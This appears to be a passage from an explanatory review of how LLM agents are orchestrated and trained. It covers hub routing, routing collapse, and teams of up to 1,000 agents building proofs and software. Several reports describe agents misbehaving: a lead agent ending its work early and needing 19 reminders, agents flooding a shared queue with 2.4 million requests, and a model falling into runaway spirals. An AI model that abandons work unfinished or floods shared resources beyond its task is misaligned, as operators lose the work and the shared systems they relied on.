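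Training may also reduce redundant calls. Early in training, the hub in *Maestro* (2026) often made several searches per task. Later, it made follow-up calls only in unclear cases, such as detailed images that needed more than one look. Its success rate was 70.1% with reinforcement learning and 52.7% without it.

### When training narrows the choice

A trained hub can repeatedly select one specialist even though others offer a better balance of accuracy and cost. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) calls this routing collapse. A hub may still be right to send most of its work to one specialist if that specialist offers the best balance. Dang and colleagues' puppeteer increasingly relied on a small group of strong agents, and they count this as an improvement.

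Relying heavily on one specialist makes the system fragile, even if that specialist is good. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) found that a hub can concentrate its calls on one or two experts that contribute only moderately to the result, and that removing the most favoured expert disrupted the whole sequence of calls. An operator could test for this by taking each specialist offline in turn before deployment.

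Su and colleagues vary the available tools and their prices from task to task during training, which makes it harder for the hub to learn to favour the same tool every time. *SkillOrchestra* builds a handbook from past runs for the hub to consult when choosing an agent, so the hub itself needs no training. The handbook estimates how well each agent performs each skill and what it costs. The method scored up to 22.5 percentage points higher than earlier trained hubs, and learning cost 300 times less than for ToolOrchestra. An auditor can also read the handbook and correct wrong entries, which is much harder to do with a network's weights. However, a weaker hub may misjudge which skill a task needs, so it does better with broader skill categories.

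The opposite failure is to delegate little or nothing. Ye and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling tools when trained to match the shortest successful run.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works and found no reinforcement-learning method designed explicitly to train the decision to stop. The puppeteer does learn when to finish, but mainly because each extra step reduces its reward.

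### Teams of hundreds of agents

Some runs with many thousands of decisions succeeded in 2026, which would almost never happen if errors simply accumulated. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. All of them ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

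Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, using dozens of agents under a researcher's direction. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by recording how each statement depended on others and which were ready to prove. According to Anthropic, it also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse existing work.

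The 1,000 agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They produced a third as many tokens as the September team, and their proof was one seventh as long. Losing track of the project therefore seems to be less of a problem for the newer model, at least when it has a good shared record.

But the model did not have to plan everything. The team received a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results proved in September. Ordinary code also did much to keep the run on course. The list made a missing proof easy to detect, and a proof checker rejected any faulty step, so a mistake in a proof wasted time but could not spread through the finished work. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a check this strict.

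Stopping too early apparently remained a concern, since the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work, and for when it repeats existing code instead of merging it.

The effect of the surrounding software is clearer when the models stay the same. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes such a comparison at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Teams of agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with some agents planning and others writing code. After four hours, the teams using Cursor's new software passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, while those using the old software passed between 11% and 77%.

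With the old software, planners often duplicated each other's work without knowing it. A team running on Grok 4.5 built three separate packages for the same query language and had more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Lin's group paused it. With the new software, the same model had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Some fixes were instructions, such as telling planners never to decide the same question in two branches of the work. Others were rules the software enforced, such as blocking changes to a file that had grown too large. Newer models did not always behave better. GPT-5.6 Sol fell into runaway spirals that Lin had not seen with the others, and the group dropped it from the test.

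Anthropic found a similar mix of progress and remaining faults when teams of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were poor in every version.

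Redundant calls can also multiply when several agents work together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the queue accepted 117.

Other results favour giving one model all the information. Anthropic divided the facts behind a decision among four agents, so that they could find the best option only by sharing what each knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the best option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved a shared resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the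 group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

The best remedy depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the same agents again.
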